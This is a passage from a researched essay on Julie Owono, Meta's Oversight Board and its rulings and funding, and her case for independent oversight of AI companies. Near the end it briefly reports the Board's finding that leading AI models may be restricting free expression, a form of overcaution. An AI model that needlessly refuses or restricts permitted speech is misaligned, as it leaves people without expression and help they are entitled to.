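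These statements are compatible because Meta voluntarily promised to obey the rulings and has done so, although the Board has no legal power of its own. The more serious limitation is that each ruling covers so little. In the Hun Sen case, Meta had to delete one video but could still decide what to do about the account that posted it.

Owono's better argument is about changes to Meta's systems. On the sponsored podcast, she answered the complaint that 60 cases a year is very few by saying that the Board chooses cases that expose problems that affect everyone. Meta now tells users which rule they have supposedly broken. When it removes a post at a government's request, it tells them so and, unless the law forbids it, names the government body that asked. These notices give users some of the information that ISF could not get from outside, although a notice after the removal does not show that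 Meta examined the request properly.

Her third example was cross-check, a system that gave high-profile users extra review before Meta removed their posts. She said the Board had exposed it. The Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, credits a Facebook whistleblower with revealing cross-check. The Board found out how the system worked and made 32 recommendations. Posts from favoured users had stayed up for days or longer while awaiting review. Meta reported that the time to resolve 90 percent of the reviews created in the first half of 2023 had fallen by 96 percent from the previous six months.

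Owono also argues that moderation errors fall hardest on people who are already marginalised, including speakers of less-resourced languages, people in conflict zones, and journalists and activists facing coordinated harassment. The Hun Sen case is consistent with this, since two moderators missed an explicit threat in a Khmer speech, though the video's length may also have been a reason. Stronger evidence comes from a review that Meta commissioned, on the Board's recommendation, of its moderation during the May 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reviewers found that Meta's moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, and blamed much of the bias on poor guidance to moderators and a shortage of language skills, which had also left antisemitic posts online.

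Her claim is probably right, but proving it would take error rates for each language and region. The Board has asked Meta to publish the data it uses to measure the accuracy of its enforcement against violent threats, and Meta has not provided it.

### Criticism and the Board's replies

Douek accepts that the Board has become meaningfully independent of Meta, brought about real reforms and revealed systems that were otherwise opaque, but she criticizes the quality of its work. She argues that the Board applies human rights law superficially, without explaining how rules written for governments should change when a private company applies them. She also says that it avoids definitive answers in the hardest cases and counts the recommendations Meta has adopted without finding out whether users are better off.

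The Hun Sen decision partly answers the charge of avoidance, because the Board took a clear position against a sitting head of government. On the first objection, the five-year report acknowledges that applying state obligations to a company takes "interpretation and imagination", but mostly restates that the Board has done this.

According to the report, Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. It also reports that after Meta began allowing a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29 percent across the same pages, groups and accounts. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. These figures suggest that the changes let more people speak, but they don't show how many of the additional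 posts were harmful or how often Meta still removes legitimate posts.

The 75 percent figure needs more caution because it rests on a looser standard. Carozza told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that about three quarters of recommendations were either fully implemented or on their way. A simple percentage also gives a change to video review the same weight as the suspension of a prime minister. Even a recommendation that Meta reports as implemented may have achieved little. In June 2025 Meta said it had adopted the framework for election integrity that the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. The five-year report listed this as an advance but noted that the Board had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work performed.

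Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a Brussels-based campaign group, said in eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work* that moderation on Meta's platforms had become worse since the Board began, with Meta moderating less in the name of free speech. He believes effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, and have the power to change how the platforms work.

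The decline he describes may not be the Board's fault. At the start of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of fact-checking in the United States and looser rules on subjects such as immigration, and in April the Board publicly criticised the changes. But this supports Penfrat's point about power, because the Board could object but could not stop Meta. They also judge success differently, as the Board sees an increase in political posts as a gain for expression, while Penfrat worries about what Meta no longer moderates.

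In *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, written for the technology publication Platformer, Newton found that few people were satisfied with how the Board had turned out after five years. In its own report, the Board concedes that it has had "frustrations", that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and that no other platform has copied the model. But it says that no other outside body can question Meta in the same way, and that publicity sometimes leads Meta to fix a problem after first refusing.

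On the podcast, Carozza defended the Board's cost by saying it was less than 0.01% of Meta's annual revenue. The $30 million a year that Meta promised in 2024 was closer to 0.02% of its revenue that year. Either amount is tiny for Meta, but that does not show that the Board is good value.

### Funding and remit in 2026

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back when it dislikes a ruling, but it can still let the money run out. It committed $130 million at the launch and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, and later promised at least $30 million a year.

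In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the budget significantly for 2026 and signalled more cuts for the next two years. Staff expected further layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases.

On 28 May the Board announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* gave no amount, but Reuters put it at $13 million. Earlier funding already lasted until 2027, so the new money seems to be the budget for 2028, at less than half the former annual minimum. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028* (Tolomia, 2026) cited an Engadget report that only half of the reduced 2028 funding had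 reached the Board, while talks about its future continued. Those talks include whether the Board can work for other companies, and it has been presenting its experience as a model for AI developers.

The Board's remit has grown since it began with posts on Facebook and Instagram. It later added warning screens and Threads, Meta's text-based network, and in 2026 it started a trial of reviewing Meta's decisions to remove or restrict whole accounts. Owono had documented a similar problem at ISF. By June the Board had examined a ban and found "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The trial may not help in a case like Hun Sen's, where Meta decided to leave the account alone.

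The Board has continued to overrule Meta on individual posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it ordered the removal of a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. In September it called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget.

On 20 October the board's co-chairs, who do not include Owono, criticised Meta for two election-year errors: acting against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why No Kings had not been on the cross-check list, which is meant to ensure human review before Meta acts against important civic groups.

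Owono said on the podcast that she would no longer be a member in five years because of the term limit. Members can serve three terms of three years, so she could stay until 2029, a few months beyond the period that Meta has agreed to fund.

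## University posts and the move into AI governance

Most of Owono's university posts began shortly before or after Meta appointed her to the Board. They are fellowships and affiliations, and she does not appear to have held a faculty post. They let her work on projects and take part in research centres' events. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), reporting on a panel with Owono and the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, called Ajunwa a faculty associate and Owono an affiliate.

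| Institution | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Fellow, then affiliate | Fellow in 2019–20, affiliate afterwards |
| Digital Civil Society Lab, Stanford | Non-resident fellow | 2019–21 |
| Program on Democracy and the Internet, Stanford | Fellow, and head of the Content Policy & Society Lab | From September 2021, apparently over by March 2024 |
| Human Rights Center, UC Berkeley | Research fellow | From 2024 |

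At Harvard she took part in public debates about platforms, including an October 2020 discussion with Douek, who later criticised the Board, about how platforms were preparing for disinformation campaigns in the US election. According to Stanford PACS, her Stanford fellowship aimed to make the case for including civil society in content moderation and to bring the different sides together. At Berkeley she researches how AI affects marginalised people and digital economies around the world.

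### The Content Policy & Society Lab

Stanford announced the Content Policy & Society Lab on 7 September 2021, with Owono as executive director and Niousha Roshani, a specialist in technology, business and human rights, as her deputy. The Lab was meant to test a multistakeholder approach, in which companies, governments, civil society and researchers work out rules together. Stanford PACS's *Program on Democracy and the Internet Launches New Content Policy & Society Lab* (2021) also lists content moderators, who apply the rules daily and know where they fail, among the participants.

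In the planned workshops, a company, government or civil society group would present a problem it had faced and the solutions it had explored. The other participants would add what they knew. For example, a company could explain how it enforces a rule, and a local campaigner could explain what a slogan means. The first workshop, planned for October 2021, was about posts involving dangerous organisations. The Lab also wanted small hubs at universities and local non-profits in other countries.

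The Lab's main product was supposed to be its method, which others could copy. *What The Multistakeholder Approach Can Bring to Content Policy Debates* (2021), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of a seminar with Owono and Roshani, describes the Lab as an experiment and a "safe space" for sharing knowledge. Private talks can make companies more candid, but they prevent outsiders from seeing whether campaigners had any influence. Unlike the Oversight Board, the Lab could not make a company act on what it heard. No change to a platform's rules is known to have come from the Lab's workshops.

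The Lab is probably inactive, although nobody seems to have announced its closure. Owono still used the title of executive director in 2022. Her 2025 biography from the Oxford Martin School mentions no current project at the Lab. Silicon Flatirons' *Julie Owono Assevini*, an undated speaker profile, describes the Lab's work in the past tense. Owono did not mention the Lab when she recommended "academic labs" as a check on AI companies in March 2026.

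### The roundtable on Nigeria's Twitter ban

Owono had tried the method in August 2021, a month before the Lab launched. That June, Twitter had removed a post by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, which *3 things to know about Nigeria's Twitter ban* (Grossman, Hundley and Bishi, 2021) describes as a thinly veiled threat against secessionists. Two days later the government announced that it was suspending Twitter. The block began on 5 June, according to Freedom House's *Nigeria's Twitter Ban Is a Bellwether Case for Internet Freedom* (2021).

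The dispute combined the two subjects of Owono's career, since a moderation decision about one post had led to a block on every Twitter user in the country. It also suited a roundtable, where Twitter could explain its rule, officials could say what they wanted from the company, and civil society groups could speak for users who had no part in the dispute.

Stanford PACS calls the event the first roundtable on the ban with several kinds of participants, and says companies, civil society organisations and governments took part. It does not name them, so it is unclear whether Twitter or the Nigerian government attended. Owono hoped the event would start a longer process, and the Lab may have been that process. The ban continued until January 2022, and there is no evidence that the roundtable shortened it. The clearest victory for users came in July 2022, when, according to Robert F. Kennedy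 Human Rights' *Nigeria #TwitterBan*, the ECOWAS Court declared the ban unlawful.

### Automated moderation and local knowledge

Owono's interest in AI predates these fellowships. UNESCO published a video of her on AI and human rights in February 2019. A University of Notre Dame biography describes her fellowship project as a policy and technical solution for bringing local knowledge and context to algorithmic moderation.

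An automated moderation system typically learns from posts that people have labelled as breaking a rule or not, then estimates how likely a new post is to break that rule. If the likelihood is high enough, the system removes the post or sends it to a person. When the system has few examples in a language, it can miss real threats and remove harmless posts.

More examples do not solve the problem of context. Suppose someone jokes about a minister in Camfranglais, the Cameroonian slang that mixes French, English and local languages. A system might recognise a word for hitting and remove the post, missing that the phrase is a common way of saying the minister lost an argument. If the company treats the removal as correct and trains the system on it, the system will repeat the mistake. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues),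 describes a similar process in which systems can learn "the wrong lessons over time". It also mentions breast cancer awareness posts that Meta removed because its algorithms detected nudity but missed the posts' purpose.

Local reviewers could correct the labels and explain new slang, but they may disagree, especially during a conflict. The project is also in some tension with Owono's reply to Sonatel that free expression is a universal norm, because a government could describe its own censorship as local context. The two are compatible if local experts decide what a phrase means and human rights law determines whether a platform may remove it.

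It is unclear whether the technical half of the project produced anything. Stanford PACS lists the project's product as an "Initiative for Multistakeholder Content Moderation", which suggests that the project became the Lab.

Meta now plans to rely more on advanced AI models and less on outside moderators. The Oversight Board says in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that this could improve moderation in languages with little training data, as long as Meta collects and publishes more evidence about the results. Owono is more cautious. She accepts that only AI can keep up with the volume of posts, but doubts that it understands culture, humour and legitimate political criticism, and thinks it could worsen inequalities between languages. The Board has also begun research, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), on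 how the whole industry should use language models for moderation.

### UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI and other advisory work

In 2020, Owono was part of the 24-member expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Governments then negotiated changes, and UNESCO's member states adopted the text in November 2021. The Recommendation, which is not legally binding, calls for human oversight of AI and assessments of its effects on people, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Her biographies describe it as the first global standard on the subject but do not specify which parts she worked on.

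She was also a member of the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada created to bring governments and experts together. Its working groups published reports and ran projects on subjects such as responsible AI and data governance but had no power to regulate. The Stanford Law School biography from March 2024 lists her as a current member, while the Berkman Klein Center's later profile lists her as a former one. Neither identifies which working group she joined or what she contributed.

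Owono has served on two World Economic Forum councils, the Global Future Council on AI for Humanity and the Council on the Connected World. She also advised the US State Department on democracy and content moderation, moderated an Aspen Institute discussion on the oversight of AI, and held a civil society seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative. No public record connects her to a particular clause or policy that came out of this work.

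### Her case for outside oversight of AI companies

On 8 March 2025, Owono joined Ajunwa and Satwik Mishra, of the Center for Trustworthy Technology, on a panel at SXSW, the technology and culture festival in Texas. According to SXSW's *The Crisis or Hope of Global AI Governance?* (2025), the panel would present examples of marginalised communities governing AI themselves while the major powers pursued an arms race. Ajunwa organised the panel, so the description may not be Owono's argument.

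Her lecture at Oxford on 12 June 2025 was closer to her own work. Its abstract, in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Ensuring AI Accountability* (2025), begins from the claim that social media has shown that innovation "cannot reliably be left to govern itself". It presents the Oversight Board as the only existing model in which an outside body can make binding decisions for a technology company.

Owono developed the argument in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security essay published on 27 March 2026. Her main example of a company failing to restrain itself is Anthropic, which had promised not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place but largely dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Owono also mentions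 OpenAI, whose safety committee does not publish its decisions and did not stop the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution.

Owono trusts governments no more than she trusts companies. Gabon suspended social media, citing false information and cyberbullying. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised deepfakes of women and children. Owono understands the temptation to ban a service whose owner ignores legal orders, but doubts that a complete ban passes the three-part test. She admits there is no definitive answer on how to punish such a company.

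She therefore wants a "third way", made up of independent boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users. The idea extends an argument she made in 2022, when she compared platforms' rules to the *lex mercatoria*, the commercial law that medieval merchants made for themselves. She called the modern version *Lex Platformia* and said it needed outside accountability to work. The comparison is imperfect because platform users, unlike the merchants, have no say in the rules, but this difference supports her call for outside accountability.

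She recommends that AI companies be overseen by a body that chooses its own members, makes binding decisions and acts before harm occurs. It should include engineers, health specialists and people harmed by platforms, as well as lawyers. Several companies should fund it, and it should report in plain language whether they carried out its decisions. She also wants investors to treat its findings as relevant to a company's value. She cites a study of 52 listed US companies in which those with formal accountability structures had steadier share prices. This is only a correlation, and stable companies may be more likely to set up such structures.

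Owono's writing on AI covers military use, surveillance, deepfakes, health chatbots and moderation. She does not appear to have published a view on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites the Oversight Board as an existing example in its discussion of how such boards could reduce risks, including power-seeking AI.

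### How far the Board's model fits AI

The Board usually acts after Meta has made a decision about a post. This delay is tolerable when Meta can restore the post, but a company cannot recall a downloadable AI model once people have copied it. Owono acknowledges this problem and calls purely reactive oversight "structurally too slow for AI". She proposes a mandate to anticipate risks. That would require a very different institution, with access to unreleased models and staff who could test them, but she discusses neither requirement.

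She also leaves open what the binding decisions would be about. On the Lawfare podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier contrasted an easy decision about a hateful post with deciding whether a company should develop an AI agent that would replace 10,000 jobs in three days. Few people have the expertise for the second decision, and no existing rule settles it. Kenji Yoshino, a member of the Board, replied that the same principles of good governance apply even if the subject is different. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) lists these principles as independent and representative members, standards that the company cannot change at its convenience, and published reasons. They would make a decision more credible, but they don't determine whether a body should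 be able to stop a model's release.

The power to change a system's design is harder to transfer because the Board does not have it. Yoshino thinks the Board's recommendations, which address the causes of bad decisions, have had more impact than its binding rulings, but Meta can refuse recommendations. Owono proposes that Meta let the Board present its annual report to the company's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting. This would put more pressure on Meta but give the Board no new power, and even shareholders have limited influence because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

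Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works at a higher level, appointing a majority of the company's directors, who can in principle decide what Anthropic builds. Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. A trust could oversee strategy while a public board hears complaints from users, and Yoshino said there was room for both.

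Both arrangements began with a company's consent. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, said on the podcast that other platforms had considered similar boards and decided their reputations were not bad enough to need one. Yoshino said companies had turned the Board away, partly because they could read its published decisions for free, and predicted that AI companies would not act before a large crisis. Owono's example supports this pessimism. Anthropic abandoned a voluntary promise under competitive pressure, and an AI company could abandon a voluntary board for the same reason.

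Her proposed industry fund would at least prevent one company from controlling the money. She compares it to the universal service funds that pay for wider internet access, though years earlier she had complained that African states were leaving such funds unspent. If contributions were voluntary, the fund would still depend on companies' consent. Making them mandatory would require a law, so her third way would depend on the governments it is meant to balance.

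Some critics think a board can make matters worse by giving a company undeserved credibility. In 2025, Meta relaxed its moderation rules without the Board's input. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a group of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers, then urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Owono stayed, and says she publicly denounced Meta's retreat and warned that it would lead to more censorship. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence that the Board had slowed regulation. Europe passed its Digital Services Act after the Board began work, which supports his point there, but he is defending his own institution, and it is hard to know what lawmakers would have done without the Board.

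The Board is trying to extend its work to AI. In July 2026 it reported that leading models might be restricting free expression (Bell, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026). On 1 October it addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, AInauten's summary of an Engadget report, some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with the Board, but Meta has so far declined to allow it.

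Owono also works on AI governance outside the Board. On 28 September 2026 she published *The AI Governance Momentum* in Just Security, part of a series that aims to describe a "meaningful, multistakeholder, and globally relevant" way to hold AI companies accountable.
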